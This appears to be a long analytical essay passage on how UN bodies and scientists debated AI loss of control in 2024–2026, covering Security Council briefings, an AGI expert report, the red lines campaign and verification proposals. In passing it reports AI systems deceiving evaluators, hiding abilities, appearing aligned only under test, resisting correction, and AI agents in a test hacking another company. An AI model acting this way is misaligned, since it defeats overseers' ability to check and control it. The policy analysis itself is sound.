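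The Panel is still probably the most useful thing that worried researchers got from these four texts. It gives them a permanent place in the UN to examine loss of control, and governments cannot edit what they write. But there is little evidence that their warnings led to its creation. States also left "risks" undefined in its mandate, so members may study loss of control but do not have to.

### Why developing countries put access first

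Explaining why it joined the consensus in August 2025, the Group of 77 said AI could improve public services, widen access to education and health care, and speed up development, but poorer countries would benefit only if international rules ensured fair access. Otherwise, it said, AI would widen the existing technological gap. The bloc therefore wanted developing countries to take a full part in writing the rules, and the rules to respect national sovereignty.

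The argument is strong because the harm it describes is already happening. The Compact's zero draft put the number of people without internet access at 2.6 billion. A health minister whose clinics are offline can be sure that patients are missing out, while scientists still disagree about whether AI could ever escape human control. A poor country with a small delegation can press only a limited number of demands, so it has good reason to focus on access.

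Access could also help with safety. A government without AI specialists cannot test a model, judge a company's assurances or tell whether an alarming finding by the Panel is sound. This lends some support to the Group of 77's request that the Panel itself offer fellowships or training.

Wider access to AI does nothing to prevent a loss of control somewhere else. If a company in California or Beijing built a system that nobody could stop, people in Nairobi would be in danger too. Some experts outside the West seem to have seen this, since in the Advisory Body's survey they were more worried about unintended autonomous actions than Western experts were. A sentence on loss of control would have cost developing countries no money and need not have replaced anything on capacity-building.

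Access and safety can also conflict. Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) notes that the drafters added "open AI models" to the Dialogue's topics in that revision. Anyone can download such a model and adapt it to a local language or run it without paying a foreign company, which makes it attractive to poorer countries. But once people have downloaded it, its developer cannot take it back if someone finds a way to use it to build weapons. The adopted text calls for discussion of how to develop open models and does not mention this danger.

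Developing countries won several paragraphs on access, but little guaranteed funding. The first two drafts of the Compact proposed a fund for AI skills and computing power, with a target of 100 million dollars in voluntary contributions. In resolution 79/325, states encouraged UN agencies to help with capacity-building "within their respective mandates and resources", and asked donors to cover travel costs. Rahimi-Midani warns that without firm commitments on money and training, the gap between the leading AI powers and developing countries will grow.

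## Did the scientists who briefed the Council in 2024 and 2025 agree?

Yann LeCun told the Security Council in December 2024 that AI would one day surpass people but still do what they asked. Nine months later, Yoshua Bengio told the Council that nobody knows how to keep such systems under control and that they could endanger all of humanity. The two men, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton, spoke at separate meetings because different Council presidencies invited them. The other briefers, Fei-Fei Li and Yejin Choi of Stanford University, did not take sides and talked mainly about who has the means to build AI.

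### LeCun and Li in December 2024

The United States chose AI as one of the signature events of its Security Council presidency, according to Security Council Report, and Secretary of State Antony Blinken chaired the meeting on 19 December. The verbatim record, *9821st meeting* (2024), lists LeCun and Li as the briefers. LeCun was chief AI scientist at Meta and a professor at New York University. Li co-directed Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI and sat on the Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board.

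LeCun thought the AI systems of 2024 were too limited to be very dangerous. He said they worked mostly with text, did not understand the real world, had no persistent memory and "cannot really reason or plan". He added that they learned new skills more slowly and less efficiently than people, or even animals. He said there was "no evidence" that these systems posed an existential risk, or were much more dangerous than search engines and textbooks.

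He had no doubt, though, that AI would eventually surpass human intellect. He said the systems that did so would be very different from current ones because they would understand the physical world, remember, reason and plan. According to the record, he then said that "probably over the next decade or two" these superintelligent systems would obey people and stay under human control. He had just said that superintelligence would not arrive tomorrow, so the "decade or two" was probably his estimate of when it would, and the record may have a misplaced full stop. If so, "probably" did not apply to his claim that people would stay in control.

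LeCun was confident because he expected guardrails to shape how AI behaves, much as "inviolable laws" would shape how people behave. But people often break laws, so the comparison works only if engineers can build guardrails that a superintelligence cannot bypass, and he did not tell the Council how they would do that.

Most of his briefing was about open AI models. He expected people to get most of their information through AI assistants, and thought many governments would refuse to let a few companies control what their citizens read. So he wanted foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt for particular uses, to be free and open source. He proposed that data centres around the world train a shared model on cultural material in every language. He also asked governments to align their rules so that they did not hinder open models.

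His main example was Meta's Llama family, which users had downloaded 650 million times since mid-2023. Meta would benefit from the rules he asked for, but that doesn't make him wrong about who should control information. A bigger problem is that openness makes his guardrails less reliable, because anyone who downloads an open model can retrain it to remove its safeguards. LeCun may have meant limits built more deeply into future systems, but he did not explain this to the Council.

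Li saw danger in misuse, and named algorithmic bias, disinformation and the misuse of autonomous systems. She did not mention human-level AI or loss of control. She said researchers still had much to learn about the scale of these problems, but she was confident that people could overcome them together. *Artificial Intelligence and the Maintenance of International Peace and Security* (Li, 2024), her own text of the briefing, combines "scientific possibility" with "urgent global responsibility".

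She shared LeCun's worry that a few companies and countries did most of the important work, but she proposed public money as the remedy. She pointed to an American pilot programme that gives researchers computing power and government data, and asked governments to do the same worldwide. She also proposed a multilateral AI research institute, a network of research centres that would pool countries' resources and set global norms for developing AI responsibly.

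### Bengio's argument in September 2025

South Korea also made AI the signature event of its presidency, according to Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). President Lee Jae Myung chaired the opening on 24 September 2025, and Bengio spoke by video. The UN's *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025) is an automatic transcript that garbles several names, so the exact wording of the speeches is less certain than in an official record. Bengio's argument is still easy to follow:

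1. AI's abilities have grown faster than experts expected, himself included, and companies now use AI to speed up AI research.
2. If the trends continue, some AI systems could surpass most people at most cognitive tasks in as little as five years, or perhaps ten.
3. Scientists do not know how to design AI that will always follow instructions and never harm people.
4. If AI passes human abilities before anyone can guarantee its safety, it could operate "irreversibly outside of anyone's control" and put humanity as a whole at risk.
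5. Governments should plan for this even if the probability is small.

Bengio said the data on AI's progress were very clear, though he gave the Council no figures. He said he had no crystal ball, and his forecast depended on the trends continuing. The UN press summary leaves out that condition, which makes him sound more certain than he was.

His evidence that scientists cannot make AI reliable was weaker. He said an OpenAI study had found that current designs cannot avoid hallucinations, which are false statements that AI systems present as fact. But OpenAI wrote in its own summary of its research that month that models could avoid hallucinations by declining to answer when unsure. Even if hallucinations were unavoidable, people might still be able to correct a system that produced them.

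He also mentioned chatbots that had endangered people in mental health crises, and deepfakes. The chatbots are fair evidence that companies cannot fully control their products' output, but deepfakes are poor evidence of misalignment because a system that makes one is usually doing what its user wants. By then, researchers had published several tests in which an AI system had resisted correction. These would have supported Bengio's argument better than either example, but he did not cite any of them.

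Loss of control was one of three risks that he took from the International AI Safety Report. Another was that a few companies, countries or individuals could use very capable AI to gain economic, political or military power over everyone else. The third was that AI could help malicious people develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks and spread disinformation. A delegate could therefore reject his argument about loss of control and still accept much of his case for catastrophic risk.

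Bengio said the Safety Report separates what scientists agree on from what they dispute. He marked his claim about irreversible loss of control as his own opinion by saying "I believe". But he was speaking as both the report's chair and a campaigner for new rules, and a delegate listening through an interpreter could easily have missed that he had switched from describing the report to giving his own view.

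He asked governments for four main things:

- much more research on safe AI, such as his non-profit LawZero's "Scientist AI", which is meant to check whether other AI systems follow safety rules
- technology that lets countries verify that others are keeping an agreement on AI
- international red lines, which he and about 200 others had called for earlier that week
- enough visibility into AI companies, and enough control over what they do, that they do not make the biggest decisions behind closed doors

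Verification was the most useful of these proposals for the Council because its members include rival powers that would not trust each other's promises. Bengio noted that nuclear agreements had also needed technical ways to check compliance. He said researchers were working on software and hardware for verifying AI agreements, and he referred members to a brief on verification by the Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board. The UN press summary mentions his requests for research and government oversight but omits verification and red lines.

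### Choi asked who gets to build AI

Yejin Choi, a computer scientist, argued that the AI industry had put too much of its money and energy into scaling, the method of training ever larger models on more data with more computing power. She accepted that the results were impressive, but said that only a handful of companies in a few countries could afford the method, so most of the world's researchers could not experiment with the most advanced systems. She said that science loses ideas as a result, and that the models reflect narrow cultural assumptions and work less well in many languages other than English.

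She wanted researchers to develop smaller systems that learn from much less data and recognise what they don't know. She pointed out that children gain common sense by observing the world, without reading endless text from the internet. She said access should be the "North Star", and asked governments to fund risky research that companies would avoid, share data sets and computing power, and pay for fellowships and exchanges.

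Choi mostly addressed who gets to build and use AI, while Bengio asked whether anyone can control it. Their positions were compatible, and they agreed on some points. Both worried about power collecting in a few hands and wanted everyone to share the benefits. An AI system that recognised the limits of its knowledge would also serve both their aims, because it would be safer and cheaper.

Their proposals could still conflict. If researchers found a way to build very capable AI with little data and few chips, many more people could build it, including some Bengio would not want to have it. Verification would also be harder if developers no longer needed large data centres. Neither briefer discussed this, and no Council member asked about it.

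### What LeCun and Bengio disagree about

LeCun and Bengio agree on more than their reputations suggest. Both expect AI to surpass people, possibly within a decade or so, and Bengio did not claim that the AI of 2025 could end humanity.

| | LeCun, December 2024 | Bengio, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| When AI could surpass people | Probably in a decade or two | Five to ten years, if trends continue |
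| AI at the time | Too limited to threaten humanity | Nobody can reliably control the most advanced systems |
| AI more capable than people | Will obey, within guardrails | Could escape control for good unless scientists learn to make it safe |
| Main requests | Support for open models, and rules that don't hinder them | Safety research, verification and red lines |

LeCun and Bengio disagree on the factual question of whether engineers will know how to make AI obey by the time it is more capable than the people in charge of it. LeCun assumed they will, while Bengio said they don't know how now and nothing guarantees they will learn in time.

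Neither man could prove his answer, because both relied on evidence about existing systems. LeCun pointed to the limits of those systems, but he expected future ones to be very different. Bengio pointed to problems that engineers cannot solve today but may solve in ten years. Still, Bengio needed to show only that loss of control was possible, which is much easier to defend than LeCun's claim that it would not happen. LeCun gave the Council little reason to accept that claim.

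In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. This is hard to reconcile with LeCun's earlier claim that AI cannot really reason. He could answer that writing a proof is very different from planning in the physical world, and the word "really" makes his claim harder to disprove.

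The Olympiad did not test memory, knowledge of the physical world or speed of learning. Choi's comparison with children suggests that she, too, thought AI still learned inefficiently in September 2025, although this was her opinion, not an experimental finding. Nobody can test LeCun's most important claim, that superintelligent systems will obey, until such systems exist, but tests of weaker systems can show whether AI becomes easier or harder to control as it improves.

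### How members used the briefings

In December 2024, no Council member cited LeCun's doubts about existential risk or took up his plan for a shared open model. At least nine named disinformation or manipulated information as a danger, minutes after he had called predictions of a flood of it "clearly overblown". Blinken, whose government had invited LeCun, said states and other groups were increasingly using AI to distort public opinion and that this would only get worse.

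South Korea's ambassador was the only member's representative to warn explicitly that threats could come "not only from humans abusing AI but also from AI being out of human ...". In 2023, Ecuador and Mozambique had both spoken about AI as a possible threat to human survival. Neither did so this time, and Mozambique's foreign minister mentioned only "unintended consequences". Each country had a different representative this time, and LeCun may have had nothing to do with the change.

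Ten of the fifteen members sat on the Council for both meetings and heard both LeCun and Bengio. The table compares what the two scientists said about danger and control, based on the UN Security Council record and the UN transcript.

| Member | December 2024, after LeCun and Li | September 2025, after Bengio and Choi |
|---|---|---|
| Algeria | Military AI, manipulated information, unequal access | Military AI, sovereignty, unequal access |
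| China | AI should stay "under control", especially in weapons | AI should remain under human control; terrorists might misuse it |
| France | Autonomous weapons, disinformation, cyberattacks | The same |
| Guyana | Autonomous weapons, cyberwarfare | Autonomous weapons, cyberattacks, evasion of sanctions |
| Russia | AI must not dominate people | A race to build AI could be an existential risk |
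| Sierra Leone | Disinformation, military AI | Military AI, power held by a few countries and companies |
| Slovenia | An "existential threat", a phrase it credited to Guterres; AI targeting in Gaza | The same phrase; weapons that hallucinate |
| South Korea | AI might get out of human control | AI might "escape human control" |
| United Kingdom | AI could escalate conflicts | Superintelligence is "on the horizon"; biological weapons, miscalculation |
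| United States | Cyberattacks, surveillance, weapons that malfunction | "So-called existential risk" is an obstacle to progress |

South Korea gave much the same warning after both sets of briefings. In 2025 President Lee quoted Hinton's description of AI as a cute tiger cub, and added that the cub might grow up to devour people. He described a dystopia in which AI had escaped human control, but the harms he listed were disinformation, terrorism and cyberattacks, all of which people can cause with AI they control.

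In September, Russia's representative gave a warning close to Bengio's. He said that countries racing to develop a "still unknown and uncontrolled technology", without doing enough to make it safe, could endanger humanity's future. He did not credit Bengio, and he still opposed dealing with AI in the Council, where he thought Western states had too many seats.

Two members drew more directly on Bengio's work. David Lammy, Britain's deputy prime minister, mentioned the Safety Report and Bengio's role as its chair, but Britain already provided the report's secretariat, so he was also promoting British policy. Slovenia's president, Nataša Pirc Musar, took up Bengio's points about transparency and the lack of trust between countries. Of all the speakers, she also came closest to LeCun's view of current AI, calling it "neither artificial nor intelligent" because it hallucinates all the time. She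 did not find this reassuring, since armies might put the same technology into weapons.

The United States rejected Bengio's case most sharply. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, listed existential risk alongside social equity and "climate catastrophism" as "ideological fixations". He did not cite LeCun or any other scientist. He also said the United States would "totally reject" efforts by international bodies to take central control of AI. Nine months earlier, Blinken had told the Council that it should help to set, update and eventually enforce international norms on AI. The change of president explains this reversal much better than any new finding about the technology.

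At each meeting, all fifteen members mentioned development, disinformation or other civilian uses of AI. But when Denmark, France and Pakistan called for human control in 2025, they meant control over weapons. Some of the other countries in the September debate spoke almost entirely about military matters. In the last sitting, transcribed in the UN's *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, Turkey spoke about the responsible use of AI by armed forces, and Malaysia about Israel's reported use of AI in Gaza. Montenegro mentioned artificial general intelligence on the opening day, but only as a subject for the Global Dialogue.

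Neither meeting produced an agreed text. In September, Slovenia asked the Secretary-General to brief the Council regularly on AI, and Morocco suggested a measure like resolution 1540, which requires states to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists and other non-state groups. Morocco's measure would address misuse but not loss of control. The Council's closest agreed text was a presidential statement on scientific advances in general, issued at a meeting in October 2024 under Switzerland's presidency, before any of the four scientists spoke. The Swiss delegate said in December that members had used the statement to express their determination to take such advances into account more systematically.

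### How much the choice of briefers matters

A leading scientist told the American meeting that there was no evidence of existential risk, and nine months later an equally distinguished one told the Korean meeting that humanity as a whole might be in danger. AI had improved in the meantime, but the briefings differed mainly because the two governments had invited different people. Neither government brought in a second scientist to dispute what its first had said about control.

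South Korea had warned the Council about loss of control before it invited Bengio, so it probably knew what he would say and wanted others to hear it. It is less clear why the United States chose LeCun, who holds that current AI is hardly more dangerous than a textbook, when the Biden administration had just launched an international network of AI safety institutes. The administration may have wanted a speaker from a large American company, or someone who would talk about AI's benefits.

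Presidencies also decide what a meeting is about. In December 2024, Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, mocked the American concept note, saying it sought rules for everyone while exempting some industries or states. He did not complain about the scientists. The published aims of the Korean debate were to maximise AI's benefits, minimise its risks and consider the Council's role, all of which members could do without answering Bengio. The only use of AI that the aims singled out was military.

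The choice of briefers decided which scientific opinions went on the record but seems to have had little effect on what members believed. South Korea warned about loss of control right after LeCun had played it down, and the United States dismissed existential risk right after Bengio had explained it. Most other members repeated concerns they already had. As in 2023, many had probably written their speeches in advance, and no member questioned a briefer at either meeting.

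The Council could reduce the presidency's power by inviting scientists who disagree to the same meeting and asking each what evidence would change their mind. LeCun and Bengio would have been a good pair, because they agree that superintelligence is coming but disagree about whether anyone will be able to control it. A presidency could also invite scientists from more countries. All four who spoke in 2024 and 2025 worked at universities in the United States or Canada, although several members complained at both meetings that a few countries dominate AI.

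## What did researchers ask of the General Assembly in 2025?

In 2025, researchers also appealed to the General Assembly, which they could do without an invitation from the Security Council presidency. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Jaan Tallinn helped write a report calling for the Assembly to hold a special session on AGI (AI that matches people across most intellectual work). In September, Bengio and Russell joined about 200 others in asking governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines, meaning uses or behaviours of AI that states would ban outright. By early December 2026, no state appeared to have turned either request into a draft resolution.

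### The former presidents' panel on AGI

The Council of Presidents of the General Assembly, a group of the Assembly's former presidents, set up the panel that wrote the AGI report. The council dates from 1992 and meets every year to discuss how to advance the UN's goals and support the current president, according to *Governance of the transition to AGI* (2025), on David Wood's blog dw2. The council has no vote in the Assembly and cannot table a draft there, and its publications do not bind governments. Wood's comparison with Britain's House of Lords therefore overstates its power, since the Lords can amend bills.

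At their 2024 meeting in Seoul, the former presidents called for a panel of AGI experts. They thought earlier international work, including the Advisory Body's, had concentrated on narrower kinds of AI. They also wanted the experts' report to "stress the urgency" of dealing with AGI. The experts may well have considered it urgent anyway, but they were asked to say so before they began their work.

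Jerome Glenn, who heads the Millennium Project, a futures research organisation, chaired the panel. The organisation's *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025) confirms that Bengio, Russell and Tallinn were members, along with Xue Lan of Tsinghua University and four people from Brazil, South Korea, Bulgaria and Costa Rica. The panel presented its report to the former presidents in Bratislava in April 2025 and published it in May.

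The experts thought AGI might well arrive before 2030, though UNCPGA (2025), the report's Dutch edition, acknowledges disagreement about the timing. In their view, countries and companies were racing to build it and putting speed before safety. New national and international rules would take years to set up, and if people lost control of an AGI system, they might be unable to regain it. The experts therefore argued that governments had to start work before anyone could be sure that AGI was coming.

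The experts' point about slow institutions is convincing, since states agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons and still had no treaty in November 2026. The date they forecast is harder to defend. They cite the International AI Safety Report and tests by the research group METR of how long a task AI can complete. Both are evidence of fast progress, but a forecast also has to assume that the progress will continue.

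The experts also wrote that frontier AI had already shown deceptive and self-preserving behaviour. This supports their worry about control, but researchers saw much of it in tests designed to provoke it, so it is better evidence of what AI systems can do than of what they usually do.

The experts listed six outcomes that governments should act to prevent:

- a loss of control that people cannot reverse
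- new weapons of mass destruction
- attacks on critical infrastructure
- extreme concentration of power
- existential risk
- the loss of AGI's benefits

The researchers wrote that AGI systems might seek to overpower humans, and that AI developers had "no viable proposal so far" for preventing such dangers with high confidence. Russell probably wrote the passage describing large swarms of autonomous weapons as a possible new category of weapons of mass destruction, an argument he had been making since 2015.

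### Five recommendations

The experts wanted the special session to consider four further proposals. The table sets each recommendation beside earlier decisions and requests.

| Recommendation | What it would do | Where the idea stood in May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Special session of the Assembly | Bring states together to discuss AGI alone | An earlier letter had asked for one |
| Global AGI observatory | Track progress towards AGI and warn states early | Drafters had twice dropped early warnings from texts on AI |
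| Certification | Identify best practices and certify AGI as secure and trustworthy | Standards bodies had no agreed definition of "safety" |
| Framework convention | Set shared aims, with stricter rules for riskier systems, and red lines | The Council of Europe had an AI treaty, but the UN did not |
| Feasibility study | Examine whether the UN should have an AGI agency | The Advisory Body had decided not to recommend an agency for now |

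A framework convention is a treaty in which states first agree on general aims and add detailed protocols later. The experts suggested that its requirements should become stricter as the risk increases, from common standards to licences to joint research facilities for the riskiest systems. They were more cautious about an agency. They mentioned the International Atomic Energy Agency as a possible model but asked only for a study, because they thought AGI far more complex to govern than nuclear energy.

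Several of these ideas were older than the panel. The letter reported in Mindplex's *UN General Assembly President Requested to Convene Special Session* had also proposed a convention that could lead to a specialised agency. The Assembly's president cannot grant such a request alone, because under the UN Charter the Secretary-General calls a special session at the request of the Security Council or a majority of member states. The researchers began without the support of the Council or the 97 governments needed for a majority.

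### What became of the AGI report

The Millennium Project announced in May 2025 that the experts had formally submitted their report to the Assembly's president, and that it expected official UN briefings in the following months. NDTV's *UN Sounds Alarm On AI Nearing Human-Like Intelligence 'AGI', Urges Action* and Oneindia's *UN Flags Risks Of Advancing Human-Like AI, Calls For Urgent Action* made the report sound more official than it was by attributing the warning to the United Nations itself.

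The former presidents gave a dinner for Annalena Baerbock, who became president of the Assembly that September. According to slides in *AGI Governance and the United Nations* (Glenn, 2025), the guests discussed the report, UN reform and the choice of the next Secretary-General. Baerbock could have tabled a draft resolution herself, but there is no sign that she did.

The Club of Rome, a group known for its studies of long-term global problems, supported the report in a 2026 open letter. The *Open letter to the President of the UN General Assembly* asks her to distribute the report to member states, arrange a briefing and work towards a special session. The first two requests suggest that her office had done neither. More than 40 people signed the letter, including Glenn and many other Club members, but no government did.

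In May 2026, Glenn still listed a request by member states for a special session as an item "for discussion" in a presentation to the former presidents (Glenn 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence*). He also listed a draft treaty. The researchers had hoped states would write such texts, but a fellow panel member, José Jaime Villalobos, was leading this one at the Future of Life Institute.

The Club of Rome also asked for one of the Scientific Panel's working groups to focus on AGI. Glenn's slides quote Bengio, by then the Panel's co-chair, as saying there was "unfortunately" no such group, though one was looking at misalignment and related safety problems.

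### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines on 22 September 2025 at the UN's 80th anniversary meeting. Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, organised it with Russell's research centre at Berkeley. The organisers asked governments to reach an international agreement with "robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026.

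The Global Call for AI Red Lines does not specify what to prohibit. Its organisers give examples on their website but say they are not campaigning for any particular one, and that scientists and diplomats should settle the definitions. They divide the examples into uses of AI (the first six in the table) and behaviours of AI systems (the last four).

| Suggested prohibition | Main danger |
|---|---|
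| Letting AI launch nuclear weapons or make critical decisions about them | Catastrophic risk |
| Weapons that kill without meaningful human control | Unlawful killing, possibly on a large scale |
| Social scoring and mass surveillance | Abuse of human rights |
| AI that deceives people into thinking it is human | Deception |
| Sexual abuse images of children, and hidden manipulation of minors | Harm to children |
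| Manipulating large populations with AI that persuades better than human experts | Damage to elections and social stability |
| Uncontrolled release of AI agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure | Catastrophic risk |
| AI that helps people develop weapons of mass destruction | Catastrophic risk |
| AI that copies or significantly improves itself without permission | Loss of control |
| AI that nobody can shut down at once if people lose control of it | Loss of control |

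Only the last two deal mainly with loss of control, so governments with quite different worries also have a reason to join. But a government could accept the ban on abuse images, which few would oppose, and claim to have answered the call without addressing loss of control, which most concerns Bengio and Russell.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines launched with more than 200 people and 70 organisations as signatories, according to its *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). They included ten Nobel laureates, among them Geoffrey Hinton, and nine former heads of state or ministers. Zeng Yi and Max Tegmark also signed. By mid-2026 the list had grown to more than 300 people and 90 organisations, but the organisers' totals mention no serving heads of state or ministers, only former ones.

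Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises claims about AI's abilities, signed because he thought governments had done too little about the risks. But he explains in *AI red lines* that he could not fully endorse the word "soon" in the statement that AI could soon far surpass people.

Among companies, the list includes Z.ai, a Chinese AI developer, but not OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Senior employees of all three signed as individuals, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The organisers do not publish the names of people who declined, so a missing name may only mean that nobody asked. The three companies have not given a reason on the campaign's site. They may have preferred the limits in their own safety policies, which they can change, to limits that a treaty body would enforce.

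Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute has argued that support for red lines is not a minority position, citing the call as evidence, Communications of the ACM reported. The call shows that many distinguished people support the idea. Because the signatories were self-selected, it can't show what share of AI researchers agree.

### Could anyone check compliance?

A ban means little if governments cannot tell whether their rivals are breaking it. The organisers say that national regulators would license and audit advanced AI and an international body would carry out independent checks, but they leave the methods to others. Three months before the launch, the Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board published a brief on those methods, and Bengio later recommended the brief to the Security Council.

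UN Interviews' *What happens when AI learns to lie?* (2026) confirms that Bengio belongs to the UN Scientific Advisory Board. The Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) does not say which members wrote it, but it thanks Russell and others for joining an expert discussion that informed it. The Board presents the brief as its own independent assessment, which may not reflect the UN's views.

The Board starts from the premise that nobody can yet look inside a frontier AI system and prove to another country how it will behave. Even the system's developers find many of its properties hard to verify. But inspectors can already check, or could soon check, some outward facts, such as how much computing power a company uses, where its chips are and whether it followed its own safety procedures. The Board names four ways to check a developer's claims: audits by people, software records that are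 hard to falsify, devices in the hardware, and legal protection for whistleblowers.

The Board thinks computing power is one of the most promising things to monitor. Training a frontier model takes so much of it that developers need large data centres, which are hard to hide. People can copy data and software in seconds, but chips are physical objects that governments can count and withhold. The supply is also concentrated, since one company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips.

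Under one scheme in the brief, a developer would notify its government or an international body before training a very capable model. The company renting out the computers would confirm that the developer had done so before giving it access. The rule would apply only to large training runs, which spares small firms. The scheme has a gap, because some AI companies own their data centres and would be checking their own notices.

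For rival states that might not trust any outside auditor, the Board considers building the checks into the hardware. Technicians could fit tamper-detecting meters that record how much energy the chips use and how they communicate. Engineers could design future chips that confirm what they have computed without revealing secrets. A third option is a data centre that the rivals build and guard together.

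If two governments agreed to tell each other before training any model above a certain size, meters might expose a large undeclared training run by showing that thousands of chips had worked together for three months. The meters would not show whether the resulting model deceives people or would resist being shut down. They are therefore much better suited to verifying a limit on the size of training runs than to verifying most of the red lines the organisers gave as examples.

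The Board acknowledges that companies could rent computers in another country, smugglers could move chips, and a state could tamper with the meters. Experts also disagreed about hardware checks between states. The most optimistic estimated that these would take tens of millions of dollars and two years before production at scale, while the most pessimistic thought them impossible.

These limits are a serious problem for the AGI panel's certification scheme. According to Glenn's slides, the scheme would verify that AGI was aligned with human values, under control and not deceptive. The UN Scientific Advisory Board returned to deception in a second brief, *AI Deception*, which its *Publications* page dates to 19 March 2026. According to the brief's summary, AI systems have already hidden their abilities and appeared aligned during tests, and current detection methods are not keeping pace. An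 inspector might therefore certify a system that behaved well only because it was being tested.

In the second brief, the Board also warned that deception "can result in the loss of control" of AI systems. This warning was more direct than anything in states' 2024 and 2025 resolutions. The Board called for shared evaluation standards, limits on AI's autonomy and access, and action before more deceptive systems came into wide use.

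The verification brief had some effect inside the UN system. The UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, cites it in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) and argues that verification will be essential for turning voluntary principles into coordinated action. But neither of the Board's briefs seems to have led to a draft resolution.

### Vague terms and present harms

The meaning of AGI changed even among the people who wanted a treaty on it. In 2024 the former presidents wrote that AGI did not exist and that most experts expected it to be able to edit its own code. The panel's report defined it as AI that matches or surpasses people at most cognitive tasks. By May 2026, Glenn was describing three stages. Some people thought the first had already arrived, while AI that could rewrite its own code belonged to the second. A government asked to join a convention on AGI could reasonably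 ask whether the convention would cover existing systems or only ones that nobody has built.

Glenn's stages are a partial answer, because states could attach the strictest duties to the later ones. The panel's risk tiers would work similarly. The red lines organisers would instead build on limits that AI companies have already written for themselves, which they say governments would need to harmonise and strengthen. They also point to the international chemical weapons watchdog, which reported in March 2026 on how people might misuse AI in its field. This is a sensible way to make a prohibition precise, though it will be easier for chemical weapons than for a phrase such as "significantly improving themselves".

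Others object that warnings about future AI draw attention away from harm people already suffer. Bengio met this objection in the Scientific Panel. In remarks that Glenn quotes, he says its members were "much more worried about current harms", inequality and concentrated power. He says resistance to more hypothetical dangers came from "ordinary academics" as well as members with ties to industry. He accepted that the members' concerns also mattered.

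The red lines organisers largely avoid choosing between the two by including surveillance, impersonation and child abuse in their examples. The AGI panel is less successful because, although it lists inequality and unemployment among the dangers, it asks for a session, an observatory, a treaty and possibly an agency devoted to AGI alone. A small delegation that could follow only a few AI negotiations would have reason to prefer one that also covered its country's present problems.

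### The end-of-2026 deadline

The organisers argued that even hostile governments can agree on bans, because nobody gains from a global disaster. They cited the Cold War treaties on nuclear and biological weapons. Those treaties are good evidence that rivals can sign an agreement, but weaker evidence that they will comply with it, since the biological weapons treaty has no inspection system and the Soviet Union secretly violated it for years. The organisers also noted that smaller countries had banned landmines without the largest military powers. That precedent would help less with frontier AI, because most of the leading developers are in the United States and China.

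The organisers had suggested several steps towards an agreement. The table compares four of them with what followed.

| Suggested step | What followed |
|---|---|
| States endorse the first red lines at India's AI summit in February 2026 | The organisers held a workshop there but report no endorsement |
| The Global Dialogue sets out red lines in an outcome document in July 2026 | States had already left any common understandings until 2027 |
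| An Assembly resolution welcomes the red lines and invites negotiations | No such draft had appeared by early December 2026 |
| Ministers from willing states launch treaty negotiations | More than 20 countries called for safeguards in September 2026, with no reported start to negotiations |

The organisers say they talked to diplomats from more than 20 countries and held six workshops in six months. They report that the same six dangers, including loss of control, came up "independently" at every workshop. But the same campaign convened all the workshops and had published its examples, so the agreement is less surprising than it sounds. The organisers also claim that leaders including US Vice President Vance and Pope Francis support binding international guardrails. Pope Francis died five months before the launch. Klare (2025) records in *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* that,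 two days after the launch, the United States told the Security Council it rejected global governance of AI.

Governments came closest to what the researchers called for in September 2026. Leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries issued a statement asking for mandatory safety measures for advanced AI, according to UNN's *World leaders want to strengthen oversight of AI* (2026). They wanted advanced AI to remain under human direction, and neither the United States nor China joined them, according to Mint's *‘Russia hoax’! Trump rejects ‘globalist scheme’ to control AI at UNGA speech*. The UN human rights chief also backed red lines. These accounts don't connect the leaders' statement to the researchers' campaign, though the leaders may have known of it.

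In November, an Assembly committee approved a Russian draft on AI by 79 votes to 57, over objections from the United States and the European Union, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). 72news.ru reported that the draft supports the existing Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue. The full Assembly was due to vote on it in December. Neither account mentions red lines or a session on AGI.

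## What does the UN's own Scientific Panel say about loss of control?

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first report on 1 July 2026. Its members wrote that people lack reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems, but they gave the subject little more than one of the report's 39 pages and did not mention extinction. In September, after AI agents in an OpenAI test had hacked another company, the Panel published a much blunter brief on the incident.

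### Who sits on the Panel

UN officials announced the 40 names on 4 February 2026, according to Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026). The General Assembly appointed them the following week by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against. Secretary-General Guterres, quoted by Euronews (2026), said the Panel would let all states "engage on an equal footing", whatever their technical capacity.

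The American vote fits Washington's rejection of UN governance of AI, which Michael Kratsios had set out in the Security Council five months earlier. That position is a weak reason to oppose the Panel itself, whose members summarise research and are not allowed to recommend policy. It is a better reason to oppose rules that other governments might later base on the Panel's findings. Paraguay may simply have sided with Washington.

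Two members, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, are nonetheless listed for the United States. China and Germany also have two each, and 34 other countries have one.

The Panel first met on 3 March, and its two elected co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. Ressa had announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines in September 2025, and Bengio had signed it. The Panel may not recommend policy, but both co-chairs had called for an international agreement less than a year before its first report.

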